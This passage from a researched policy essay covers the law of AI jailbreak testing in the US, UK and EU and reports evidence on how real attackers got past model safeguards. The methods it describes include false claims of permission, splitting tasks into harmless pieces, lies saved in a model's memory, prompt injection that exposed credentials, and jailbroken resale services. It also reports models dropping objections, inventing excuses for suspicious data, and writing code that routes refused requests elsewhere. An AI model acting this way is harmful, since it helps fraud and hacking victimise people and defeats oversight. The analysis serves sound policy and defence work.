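The provider could demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone. If that cut the share of misusers flagged to 60% and the share of others flagged to 1%, the detector would flag 300 misusers and 95 others. About three-quarters of the flags would then be correct, but 200 misusers would go unflagged.

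A provider could also truthfully report a low average error rate while flagging nearly all serious testers, who behave much more like misusers than novelists do. Suppose that 100 of the 9,500 honest accounts belong to serious testers, and that the original detector flags 90% of them, the same share as for misusers. If it also flags 385 of the other 9,400 honest accounts, or about 4%, the overall rate of wrongful flags is still 5%.

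The result depends heavily on the share of accounts that belong to misusers, and no provider seems to have published that share for jailbreak-like requests. If 5,000 of the 10,000 accounts belonged to misusers, the original detector would flag 4,500 of them and 250 of the other accounts, so about 95% of its flags would be correct. So a provider can't tell from the detector's catch rate alone how much to trust a flag.

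How much the mistakes matter depends on what the provider does next. Refusing one request usually does an honest person little harm, so a flag that is correct half the time may be enough to justify a refusal, especially when the answer could help someone make a weapon. Closing an account does an honest person much more harm and may do little to stop a determined misuser. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform in the chikungunya case, the operator regained access within days.

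Human review can raise the share of flags that are correct. Suppose staff review the 925 accounts flagged by the original detector, clearing 80% of the honest users and, by mistake, 10% of the misusers. That leaves 405 misusers and 95 others, so about four in five of the remaining flags are correct. But Anthropic banned an average of about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, and staff could hardly review that many closely. They might be able to do so for the much smaller number of cases that involve hacking or weapons.

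Reviewers would also need evidence from outside the prompts. The registration scheme that Longpre and colleagues proposed would supply some, because a plan filed before a test is harder to dismiss than an explanation offered after a ban. A misuser could file a plan too, so a plan would help most if it set limits that staff could check, such as a promise not to attack real systems.

When an unregistered user makes a request on the ordinary product, a provider can often judge how dangerous an answer would be, but it can't reliably tell whether the user is honest. That supports blocking dangerous answers for everyone who lacks special access. It is a much weaker reason to permanently ban someone whose only known offense is trying to get a dangerous answer.

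## Whether the law can sort good faith from bad faith afterwards

A provider often can't recognize a tester when a request arrives, but a prosecutor or judge who reviews the case later can also see what the person did with the answer. The safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed depends on someone judging good faith well at that later stage. In the United States, the main legal constraints on a person who tests a model without permission are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and the contract they accepted when they opened an account. Good faith counts for something under the CFAA, may not be needed under section 1201, and counts for very little under the contract.

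### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who get into a computer "without authorization" and people who exceed the access they have. Someone who types a jailbreak into their own chatbot account isn't obviously doing either, because the provider lets any customer send text to the model. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court limited the second offense to people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. It doesn't cover people who misuse information they were allowed to see.

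The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, *9-48.000*, is based on the same distinction. It tells prosecutors not to charge someone with exceeding authorized access merely for breaking the terms of a web service open to the public. A user who embellishes a dating profile may breach a contract but does not commit a federal crime by doing so. For this charge, the department requires a boundary in the computer's code or configuration, such as the one between two customers' accounts. A tester who talks a model into writing malware has not crossed such a boundary, but one who tricks an AI agent into opening another customer's files may well have.

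On this reading, a fraudster who jailbreaks a model from an ordinary account hasn't exceeded authorized access either. Prosecutors would charge the fraud, using evidence of what happened to the victims. Most jailbreaks wouldn't violate the CFAA, so nobody would have to assess the sender's good faith under it.

That changes if the provider tells the tester to stop. Once a person has received and understood an unambiguous written demand to stop, the department regards any further access as unauthorized. A tester who opened a new account after such a letter would have to rely on the policy's exception for good-faith security research. Under that exception, prosecutors should decline a case if the available evidence shows that the conduct was, and was intended to be, good-faith research. Defenders of a safe harbor have this kind of later judgment in mind, though the exception covers only security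 flaws.

The policy requires prosecutors to consult the department's computer crime section before they bring a CFAA charge. If the section advises against charging someone with exceeding authorized access, they need approval from the Deputy Attorney General's office to go ahead. But the policy gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court, and it doesn't bind companies or states. Jenner & Block found it unclear how much the policy would change in practice. *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the exception as a longstanding informal position that the department had now put in writing.

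The policy still bears the date May 2022. It contains no separate provision for AI testing of the kind that HackerOne requested in 2024.

### The 2024 copyright proceeding

Section 1201 forbids getting around a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Software can be copyrighted too, so testers worried that a provider might claim its safeguards were such a lock and that a jailbreak got around it. Every three years the Librarian of Congress may grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One exemption already covers good-faith security research, and the Justice Department took its definition of good faith from the Register's 2021 recommendations.

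The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes testers' request for an exemption of their own. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one to cover research into bias in generative models. HackerOne, OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council wanted it to also cover other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery. Klyman and other academics backed them, and Longpre spoke at the hearing. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner sent letters stressing the value of such research.

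None of the named opponents was an AI developer. ACT | The App Association, a trade group, warned of damage to "all software markets". Two organizations that manage copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs pointed out that manufacturers now put AI into players and televisions, so an exemption for AI systems might cover those too. A group called Joint Creators II objected that the supporters had not identified any digital lock they needed to break, and said that legislators should decide such questions. It also argued, as the disc organizations did, that the testers' real obstacle was the providers' terms of service.

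The Register largely accepted this last argument and recommended refusing the petition. Supporters had named three things that testers get around, and in the Register's view section 1201 probably applied to none of them:

- **Account bans.** A tester who opens a new account after a ban still enters a valid password. Most district courts that have considered the question don't count this as circumvention, even if the person had no right to the account.
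- **Rate limits.** These require users to slow down, whereas a lock in the statute's sense requires them to supply something, such as a key.
- **Safeguards.** An almost endless variety of prompts gets an answer, so the safeguards don't really control access to the software. The model also processes a jailbreak in the same way as any other prompt.

The Register added, about the new accounts, that this was "not an approval of this conduct".

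Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, called the Register's reasoning "actually good news". If a company threatens to sue a tester under section 1201 for using a jailbreak prompt, the tester can now cite the Copyright Office. Geiger had argued for the exemption on behalf of the Hacking Policy Council, so he had some reason to present a defeat as a partial win, but the Register's text supports the reading.

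The win is partial because an opinion that section 1201 probably doesn't apply is weaker than an exemption from it. The Register limited the findings to the evidence in this proceeding, and a court could disagree with them. Geiger and Chopra also warn that section 1201 probably still forbids testers from breaking encryption for research that isn't about security.

Another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), disagreed on one point. NTIA, which comments on proposed exemptions, thought that jailbreaks count as circumvention when they make a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a provider gives it. It supported an exemption. Testers who extract a system prompt therefore have one agency's view that this is probably lawful and another's that it isn't.

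The Register also said an exemption might have backfired, because exempting some tests from a law that probably didn't cover them could have implied that every other test was illegal.

### How much the testers could prove

The proceeding was also a check on the claim that fear of the law keeps people from testing. In its final rule, the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) explains that the Register recommends an exemption only if a preponderance of the evidence supports it, meaning the case for it is more likely right than wrong. The supporters didn't meet that standard.

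Longpre and colleagues cited the suspensions that Midjourney imposed on Southen. The Register of Copyrights observed that Southen had opened two more accounts and finished the project, and found no sign that Midjourney had threatened a claim under section 1201. The Register also noted that Longpre and colleagues had cited nothing to support their estimate of what such suspensions cost. Another team cut short its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspension, but it did not write that it was afraid of being sued.

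Some academics said in the record that section 1201 had a chilling effect, and NTIA gave their statements some weight. The Register called the statements vague because none named an abandoned project. That standard is hard to meet, since people seldom publish that they abandoned a study. But the supporters' concrete examples were all about lost accounts, which an exemption from copyright law wouldn't have restored.

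Better evidence might not have been enough. The Register would have had "significant reservations" about an exemption mainly for tests run on a company's own servers without its consent, because of the risk of abuse and the cost of the computing power testers would use. The usual exemptions are for people who lawfully own or have access to the thing they take apart, whereas a tester of a hosted model owns at most a subscription.

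The Register suggested that Congress might want to act, but Congress doesn't appear to have passed a law protecting AI testers as of early December 2026. Supporters can request an exemption again in the next round, due in 2027, if they find evidence that section 1201 itself hinders AI testing.

### Breach of contract

Neither the charging policy nor an exemption from section 1201 would protect a tester from a claim for breach of contract. As a lawyer for Joint Creators II told the U.S. Copyright Office, it "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations".

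Good intentions are generally no defense to a claim for breach of contract. A tester who agreed not to circumvent safeguards and then did so has broken the agreement, even if the aim was to warn the public. The provider's permission would defeat the claim, so a company's promise not to sue is useful to testers even where they face little risk of prosecution.

The threat of a lawsuit may be small. To win more than a token sum, a provider would normally have to show that the breach caused it a loss, and a few hundred prompts cost very little. It can more easily close the account, which doesn't require a court. A tester who is sued can use records of the work as a defence, but a tester who is suspended may never be able to present them unless the provider hears appeals.

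### When the image is the crime

A tester who gets a model to write a phishing email can still act in good faith by not sending or sharing it. But generating a sexual image of a child may itself be an offense, even if the tester never shares it.

The leading US case, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, is about an alleged offender, but it shows how little latitude the law gives testers. Prosecutors allege that Anderegg used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce realistic sexual images of young children, and sent such material to a minor. They charged Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing the images. According to Lee (2026), the trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, because the Supreme Court held in 1969 that people may keep obscene material at home. A later decision allows the government to ban people from keeping such images of real children,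 even at home. In 2002, however, the Supreme Court rejected most of the government's arguments for treating virtual images the same way.

The government appealed, and on August 25, 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ruled against it. In *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, Gullon-Scott (2026) describes the ruling as narrow. It protects private possession at home, as long as the images show no real person and never leave the house. Judge Lee seemed uneasy with the result and invited the Supreme Court to revisit its precedents. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age*, Calvert (2026) also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

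The decision should give testers very little reassurance. It binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and the production charge against Anderegg still stands. A tester whose prompt succeeds has arguably produced an image too. The tester might work in an office or a university, and sending the image to the provider as evidence would take it outside the home. Nobody can be sure in advance that a generated face won't resemble a real child's.

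Section 1466A of the federal criminal code, under which Anderegg faces the possession charge, contains a small test of good faith. People who have fewer than three such images can defend themselves by showing that they promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, and let nobody else see them. But this defense applies only to possession, not production, and a tester who shared the image with the provider would lose it.

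The Justice Department's policy on security research applies only to charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. For other charges, a tester with an excellent record of reporting flaws and deleting data could still depend on a prosecutor's discretion.

### Authorized testing in the United Kingdom

British law has no counterpart to the American ruling. Making or possessing these images is illegal even if they are AI-generated and kept at home. In November 2025 the minister Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that testers "could be liable to prosecution if they create illegal images during testing" (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that developers therefore can't find out when their safeguards fail or check whether a repair has worked.

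Parliament responded with a scheme based on permission. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, 2026, lets the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, authorize people to test whether a system can produce prohibited material. Regulations can then give those people a defense if the test would otherwise be an offense. The scheme covers sexual images of children, extreme pornography, and intimate images of people who haven't consented. It also covers advice on how to groom children, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025).

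The same Act creates a new offense that makes the scheme more important for researchers. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), anyone who possesses or supplies an AI model optimized to make sexual images of children can go to prison for up to five years. Offenders make these models by training ordinary ones further, and they sell them to one another. A researcher who wanted to download one to study what it can do would need authorization to possess it, even before testing it.

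The government has been fairly open about whom it wants to authorize. Hanson mentioned AI developers and public safety organizations, and the memorandum allows for officials in government departments. The memorandum doesn't rule out individuals, but the factsheet refers to "relevant organisations", so someone like Southen, who works without an institution, may have little chance of being authorized. Parliament won't vote on each name. The government argues that the list will change over time and that delays could leave gaps in testing.

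The memorandum also outlines the conditions:

- The Secretary of State can attach conditions to an authorization, change them, or suspend or withdraw the authorization.
- Testers may have to pay fees that cover the cost of approving and monitoring them.
- A tester who breaks the conditions may commit a new offense, punishable by a fine.

The details of the conditions are not yet known. Hanson promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards", which might mean rules on where testers work, who sees the images and when they must delete them. The government left these details to regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve.

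DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, notes that only some of the Act took effect on June 29, 2026. No regulations setting up the testing scheme seem to have appeared by early December, so Britain has a power to authorize testers but apparently hasn't used it yet.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) also lets ministers require AI services to reduce the risk of illegal AI-generated content. Ministers must report on their progress by December 31 unless they have put draft rules before Parliament by then. If those rules take effect before the testing regulations, a company could have to keep illegal images out of its model without a clearly lawful way to check that it has done so.

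The British approach has an advantage over a general good-faith defense, because an offender caught with these images can't claim afterwards to have been testing. Some cases must still be judged afterwards, since an authorized tester can get into trouble for breaking the conditions. But the defense described in the memorandum covers only criminal charges, so a child-protection charity with the Secretary of State's approval might still breach a provider's terms of service and lose its account.

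### The European Union's promise to evaluators

The EU has dealt with that last problem more directly. Developers can follow its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code's safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results.

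The promise holds only if the evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety, or use their findings to threaten anyone. If they come across user data, they should keep no more than they need and delete it as soon as the law allows. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. Anthropic's bug bounty policy sets no such limit.

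This comes close to the arrangement Longpre and colleagues wanted, including protection from suspension. The main difference is that evaluators must apply for access under criteria the company sets. Someone who tests the public product without asking gets no protection from the code. A company's promise also cannot protect anyone from prosecution over illegal images.

### Which tests of good faith could work

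The American policy, the European code and the proposed safe harbor share several conditions. These conditions are easier to judge than a person's state of mind because they concern actions, which may leave evidence.

| Condition | What a judge could examine | How a misuser might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester reported the flaw | The report, its date and whether the method in it works | Use the method first and report it later |
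| The tester showed restraint | The number and type of requests, and whether real people or systems were targets | Cause the harm where the provider can't see it |
| The tester deleted sensitive data | Storage devices, logs and messages | Keep a hidden copy |
| The tester did not extort anyone | Messages to the provider or to victims | Sell the finding quietly to somebody else |

Extortion is the easiest to judge because an extortionist has to make a demand, and the recipient can show it to a court. A tester who announces a publication date may sound threatening, so the European code doesn't count disclosure on terms agreed beforehand as coercion.

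Prompt reporting is nearly as good a test. A criminal who reports a working jailbreak on the day they discover it gives up most of its value, because the provider can then block it, but one who first uses it for three months of fraud gives up much less. A court can compare the date of the report with the account's history if the provider still has it. Providers may not keep that history for long, so a tester who expects a dispute should keep records too.

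Restraint takes more judgment to assess. If a tester had generated two hundred phishing emails, a judge would want to know whether the tester had planned the number in advance and whether any email reached a victim. Deletion is the weakest of the four, since nobody can prove that a copy doesn't exist. It can also conflict with reporting, because the provider may need the output to confirm the flaw. A rule to keep only what the report requires, and delete it once the provider confirms receipt, would be easier to follow than a rule to delete everything immediately.

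These conditions would mainly help clear honest testers who used their own names. For ordinary jailbreaks that produce text, a safe harbor may not need to do more than that. Courts could handle such cases without much new law, though testers would be safer if the government extended its charging policy beyond security flaws.

Someone testing a model on a provider's servers still needs the provider's consent, even if they act in good faith, because the contract still applies. When the test involves sexual images of children, even a tester who met all four conditions might have committed a crime before there was anything to report. Testing whether an image generator will produce such images requires permission from the state beforehand, and Britain still seems to lack the regulations that would allow it.

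## Whether misusers use published jailbreaks

Critics who want jailbreaks kept secret assume that misusers would copy them. Longpre and colleagues lean towards thinking that attackers already have the methods, but offer no data. Google, Anthropic and Cisco's security researchers have since described what real attackers type. In most of their cases, the attackers lied about who they were, gave the model the work in harmless-looking pieces, or went to a different model, rather than copying a researcher's jailbreak or inventing a clever one.

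### State hackers who copied public prompts

For Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), the company's analysts, with help from a language model, reviewed prompts that known government-backed hackers and propagandists had entered in the Gemini web app. The hacking groups came from more than 20 countries, and the heaviest users worked for Iran.

Google found only a "handful" of cases in which these people tried public jailbreaks. They pasted in a jailbreak, changed its last instruction to ask for something like ransomware, and failed to get past Gemini's safeguards. One group added some coding tasks to a public jailbreak. Gemini wrote a short script that converted text from one encoding to another, but refused to write the same code in a second programming language. The group then used a different public jailbreak to ask for a tool that floods websites with traffic.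 Gemini refused again, and the group gave up.

Google reproduced a prompt from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as an example of such a prompt. It didn't trace the prompts the hackers had used to any source. Both hobbyists and researchers post jailbreaks on such sites, so even a copied prompt may not have come from a paper.

The hackers may have had little reason to try harder. Most of them wanted help with debugging code, translating or researching targets, and Gemini usually gave it without a jailbreak. Google concluded that AI was not yet the "game-changer" some people claimed. Models can now do far more for hackers, who therefore have more to gain from getting past the safeguards. The 2025 evidence also covers only one product and the groups Google was already tracking, so it would not have included an ordinary fraudster who used a public jailbreak on another company's chatbot.

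### What the later reports cover

Google has since reported on attackers every few months, and the focus of its reports has changed. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a move towards "industrial-scale" use of AI. By November, it was describing attackers who "increasingly move beyond basic prompting" and run teams of AI agents. Google's short public announcement, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), also emphasizes autonomous attacks.

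According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), hackers accidentally left records of their AI sessions exposed online, and Cisco Talos collected them. This evidence, which appeared in August 2026, let Talos read the attackers' own words without relying on a provider to select the records.

Each source sees only some attackers:

| | Whose activity it covers | Period | Who is likely to be missing |
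|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February 2026 | Mainly state-backed groups, plus malware and criminal services that use AI | October to December 2025 | Groups that Google hasn't identified |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, September 2026 | Break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated, groups Google tracks, and abuse of its products | About May to September 2026 | Attackers whose victims never noticed or never called Mandiant |
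| Anthropic, September 2026 | Selected users of Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus | December 2025 to August 2026 | Typical misusers, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases |
| Cisco Talos, August 2026 | People who left logs from AI coding tools exposed | Not stated | Careful attackers |

Talos doesn't give a total number of logs either, so readers can't convert its "most" into a percentage. But it found attackers in a different way than the providers did, and it still agrees with them on how attackers get help.

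### Simple lies

Cisco Talos found that most of the time, the attacker just claimed to have permission and the model went ahead. It found no elaborate encoding or other sophisticated tricks. Many attackers said they owned the machines they were attacking. Others called the work a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag contest, and often the model required no proof.

One person said they were stress-testing the protection on their home network and asked for a tool to flood the network with traffic. The model built a basic one and began to object only later, when the person turned out to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

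Another user wanted to send mass emails about an "account update" to people who had never signed up for the account. The model called this "phishing-adjacent" but dropped the objection when the sender claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of their own website. It also made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses belonged to other companies' customers.

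A Russian-speaking fraudster told the AI tool that every target was "pre-approved" and saved this lie in its memory. The memory carries over between sessions, so the fraudster didn't have to repeat the claim each time.

State hackers tell similar lies. In late 2025, APT31, a group based in China, told Gemini that it was a security researcher trying out Hexstrike, a tool that lets a model operate hacking software. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT31 had Gemini analyze ways to attack specific targets in the United States.

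Attackers don't need a research paper to think of a pretext like this. If they did get the idea from a publication, it could just as easily have been a provider's threat report, since Google and Anthropic both described successful pretexts in such reports in November 2025.

The lies did not always succeed. When one apparent novice asked for tests of a company's systems, the model warned that this could be illegal and requested a bug bounty page or a written agreement. At other times, repeating the words "bug bounty" was enough to get help. When a Portuguese-speaking user asked for an attack on a live website, the model requested written authorization. In other sessions, saying "my own server" was enough, and in one of them the model tried about 1.9 million passwords, none of which worked. Attackers who can get a different answer by trying again have little need for published jailbreaks.

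Some of the people in the logs were probably telling the truth. One had given the model detailed instructions for a real private bug bounty, including which systems were off limits, and had prepared more than 40 findings. Talos thought this person was a legitimate researcher. In other cases, it couldn't tell whether the user had a client or had invented one. The model may therefore have been right to comply in some cases, which makes safeguards look slightly less weak than Talos's summary suggests.

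### Requests with nothing to refuse

Anthropic gives one of the few figures on how direct requests compare with indirect ones, from a case in which an attacker linked to Iran used free accounts to develop malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten of the attacker's openly malicious requests. The safeguards did less well when the attacker split the work into smaller tasks over later sessions.

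The operators of Hephaestus, a toolkit in the Talos logs, used more than a dozen AI agents, each with a narrow job, and 15 playbooks for the stages of a break-in. They chose neutral verbs for the agents' instructions and gave no agent the whole plan. Talos found almost no sign that any model objected. The operators broke into several organizations, mostly in Southeast Asia.

Criminals can put such a request inside malware too. HONESTCUE, a program that Google discovered in September 2025, sends Gemini a fixed prompt and gets back code that downloads and runs more malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group says the prompt is unlikely to look malicious to anyone who doesn't know where it came from.

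Some frauds consist almost entirely of acceptable requests. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas chatted with at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app. No single conversation showed the deception or the charges for messages, so a filter that checked one conversation at a time could detect little wrong.

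When Claude did refuse, several of the attackers Anthropic described simply asked again in milder language. The operators of an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia negotiated "sanitized wording" after Claude recognized one of their documents as political defamation. Claude also refused when a user linked to Chinese policing asked for a weekly report on potential unrest. After the user reworded the request, Claude produced advice that named ten private citizens to put under "control".

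A provider can block a public jailbreak once it knows the text, but blocking ordinary coding requests would mean refusing honest customers too. Not publishing jailbreak prompts would have made little difference to these attackers, because their methods didn't require copying any.

### Attackers who run their own tests

Misusers with more resources can look for jailbreaks themselves. Anthropic describes AI developers in China that tried to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. They especially wanted the reasoning Claude produces before it answers, which Anthropic tries to keep hidden.

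One of these developers in effect did its own red teaming. It sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make the model reveal its reasoning. The vast majority failed. The developer did not share its results, and it used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

Some of the 12,000 techniques may have come from published work, since it would be hard to write such a long list from scratch. But a developer that can test thousands of ideas doesn't need anyone to publish a finished prompt, so it is too capable to fall in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone".

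Another of Anthropic's cases is closer to what researchers publish. A Russian-speaking criminal hid instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system would process. The system followed them and revealed its credentials, including keys for several providers' models. The attacker then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to access an unreleased version of Claude, but did not succeed.

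This was prompt injection, the kind of attack that people practice in Gray Swan's contest and that the LLMail-Inject dataset contains. The case shows that criminals use prompt injection, but it doesn't show where this attacker learned it. Unlike most people who use jailbreaks, the attacker wanted the keys more than the model's answers.

### What attackers do copy

Attackers are willing to use published security work. Two of the groups in Anthropic's report used public frameworks such as PentAGI, which coordinate AI agents through the steps of a break-in. Several other operations used similar frameworks or versions of them.

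A French-speaking hacker in the Talos logs had an AI tool collect public research on React2Shell, a flaw in widely used website software. The tool then expanded published demonstration code into a system for stealing passwords and keys. The hacker had a list of 9,180 possible targets and collected files from 54. Cisco Talos saw no sign of original research into the flaw.

Misusers therefore do copy from researchers when it saves them work. A public exploit can save a hacker weeks, but a public jailbreak saves very little if telling the model "this is my server" works just as well. On this evidence, copied jailbreaks are rare because attackers have easier options. Those options may not last. If providers made models better at checking claims of permission, a jailbreak prompt that still worked would become more useful to attackers.

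That may already be true of the most closely guarded models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Claude Fable or the Mythos models, and all the hackers in its report used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Fable's stricter filters may have kept hackers out, or Anthropic may have failed to notice them. Fable had also been available to the public for only about two of the nine months the report covers. Nearly all the evidence that attackers don't need published jailbreaks comes from models with weaker safeguards, so it is little help in judging how useful a jailbreak for Fable would be to them.

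### Stolen and resold access

Some misusers need an account more than a jailbreak, because a provider has banned them or doesn't serve their country. One person in Bangladesh who produced fake political news, for example, rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

Other misusers steal access to AI services. After breaking into a company, associates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used the company's key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Anthropic points out that a stolen key gives a criminal free computing power and makes the criminal's activity look like the owner's. The criminal can also resell the key.

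According to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, Google reported that criminal demand for stolen AI accounts is growing and that prices more than doubled in 2026. One intruder used a leaked access token to set up AI services inside a victim's cloud account, leaving the victim to pay.

Rising prices show that criminals value access to commercial models, but a stolen account usually has the same safeguards as any other, so its new user still has to lie, split up the work or find a jailbreak. Some sellers get around the safeguards for their customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox, a service on the criminal market that claimed to have its own model, relied on jailbroken commercial models and free software that connects models to other tools.

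A service that sells access to a jailbroken model could make a published jailbreak more harmful than one would infer from attackers' logs. The seller needs only one working jailbreak to serve every customer, and customers can use it without seeing it. A customer's log would then contain just a plain request and a plain answer, even if the seller had copied the jailbreak from a paper. The seller can also replace the jailbreak when the model's provider blocks it, so customers don't need to keep up with new methods.

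Not every seller provides the access it advertises, however. Another group offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent requests to a different model, and its software stole the customers' login details.

### Models that answer without a jailbreak

When one model refuses, a misuser can try another. A Spanish-speaking hacker in the Talos logs set up an AI agent with the persona of a criminal hacker called Alex and told it to look for weaknesses in an app on the messaging service Telegram. The model refused. The hacker spent a lot of time trying to persuade it, then switched to an uncensored model (one without the usual refusals), which worked through the job quickly. In at least one later attack, the agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

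The platform behind the chikungunya grant application made this switch automatic. According to Anthropic, the platform's developer added software that sent biology requests to a competitor's more permissive model if Claude would refuse them. A test of the software failed if one of those requests reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had presented the job as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

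But switching models can mean getting less help. A researcher who was planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Anthropic's filters blocked high-risk virus research on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mostly clerical help with data and study design, and much less than a stronger model could have given. A published jailbreak that worked on the stronger models might have given the researcher substantially more help.

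*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test of how much models differ in what they will answer. Scale AI, a company that tests models for clients, sent 1,849 prompts to six models in September. People wrote the prompts to cover eight kinds of hacking and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another AI model graded the answers and counted a violation when an answer was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

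The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts, or about 810. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%, or no more than 18 violations each.

Oathout and colleagues conclude that strict refusals can hurt defenders while attackers switch models. If a closed model won't explain how to scan a network for open connections, an attacker can ask an open-weight one, but a developer who needed the answer has lost time. Cisco Talos gives a more serious example from July 2026, when the main cloud-based model used by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, refused to analyze the forensic data during a break-in at the company.

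By the same reasoning, a published jailbreak for a closed model adds little, because attackers can already get dangerous answers elsewhere. But the gap also suggests that removing a closed model's safeguards with a jailbreak could give an attacker much more than the model normally would. The best closed models refused or gave harmless answers to almost everything in the test, so their safeguards must be blocking a good deal.

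Which conclusion is right depends on the comparison. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a new jailbreak got one of the best closed models to give harmful answers to 60 of every 100 prompts like Scale's:

*gain over the same model without the jailbreak = 60 − 1 = 59 answers, or slightly more*

*gain over the open-weight model = 60 − 44 = 16 answers*

The second figure is probably more realistic for a routine phishing email, because an open-weight model can write one well enough. The first is more realistic for work that only the closed model can do well, such as finding an unknown flaw in a large program. Scale's test can't settle this, because a specific answer can still contain code that doesn't work.

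The test also used only single-message prompts, so it couldn't measure what happens when an attacker splits the task across several messages or keeps asking. It didn't measure responses to plain requests either, because the 20 tactics were meant to win the model's cooperation. Even the most permissive model produced violations on fewer than half the prompts. An attacker who was refused might retrain the model, which takes some skill, or find an uncensored version, which takes a little searching.

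According to Axios, the hackers in the Talos logs mostly used closed models, whatever their level of skill. This suggests that closed models still offer them some advantage, since they presumably wouldn't put up with refusals and bans if a free alternative worked equally well. But Talos's collection included records from Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which normally run closed models. Hackers who ran an open-weight model on their own machines may be harder to find this way, so closed models may be overrepresented in the logs.

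The choice may also matter less as attackers build systems that use several models. SecurityWeek reports that Google has seen state-linked groups developing AI agents for attacks, including a Chinese group that wanted to automate both the break-in and the steps after it. According to CyberInsider, one criminal used a set of cooperating agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours. A system like that could send each task to a model that would not refuse it, much as the biology platform did. A published jailbreak would then matter mainly for the few tasks that no permissive model could handle.

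### Tracing a prompt to its source

Even when a provider catches someone using a jailbreak for misuse, it will rarely know where the jailbreak came from. A researcher may publish a method, a hobbyist may turn it into a prompt, and a seller may reword that prompt for customers. The prompt the provider sees may then share no sentence with the original paper. Two people can also think of the same jailbreak independently, especially one as simple as claiming to be a security tester.

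How companies choose examples also makes copying harder to see. A failed attempt to use an old jailbreak is neither notable nor novel, so Anthropic would have had little reason to include it in its case studies. Its hacking, surveillance and weapons cases don't describe anyone using a copied public jailbreak, but thousands of people might have tried one without being included. Google's January 2025 report is unusual in mentioning such failures.

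Companies' interests may also affect what they report. A provider may prefer to write about attackers it stopped, and might hesitate to disclose that a published jailbreak had worked for someone who committed a serious crime. Cisco sells security products, so it has some reason to stress how easily attackers get past other companies' safeguards.

Providers already store prompts for a time, so they could measure copying more directly by searching for distinctive text from published jailbreaks. They could count how many accounts used a given prompt and how many of those accounts they later banned for fraud or hacking, which would separate curious users from at least some of the misusers. No provider seems to have published such a count. It would be too low, because it would miss reworded copies and anything a seller added out of sight, but it would still be better evidence than a few dozen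 selected cases.

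## What disclosure does to the number of attacks

Publishing a jailbreak can do harm even if few misusers copy it, but it can also prevent harm if it leads the provider to fix a flaw that some misusers already exploit. Longpre and colleagues disagree with critics of open publication about which effect is larger, and neither side has much data from AI. Computer security researchers have argued the same question about software flaws since at least 2000, and some have counted attacks.

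### Attacks on software flaws before and after disclosure

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) measured how attacks on software flaws changed when the flaws became public. They worked at the antivirus company Symantec, which had records from 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share them.

The researchers started with known flaws in Windows and Windows programs and identified the malicious files that exploited each one. Then they looked for those files in four years of download records. If a file had reached someone's computer before the flaw became public, an attacker had been using the flaw in secret.

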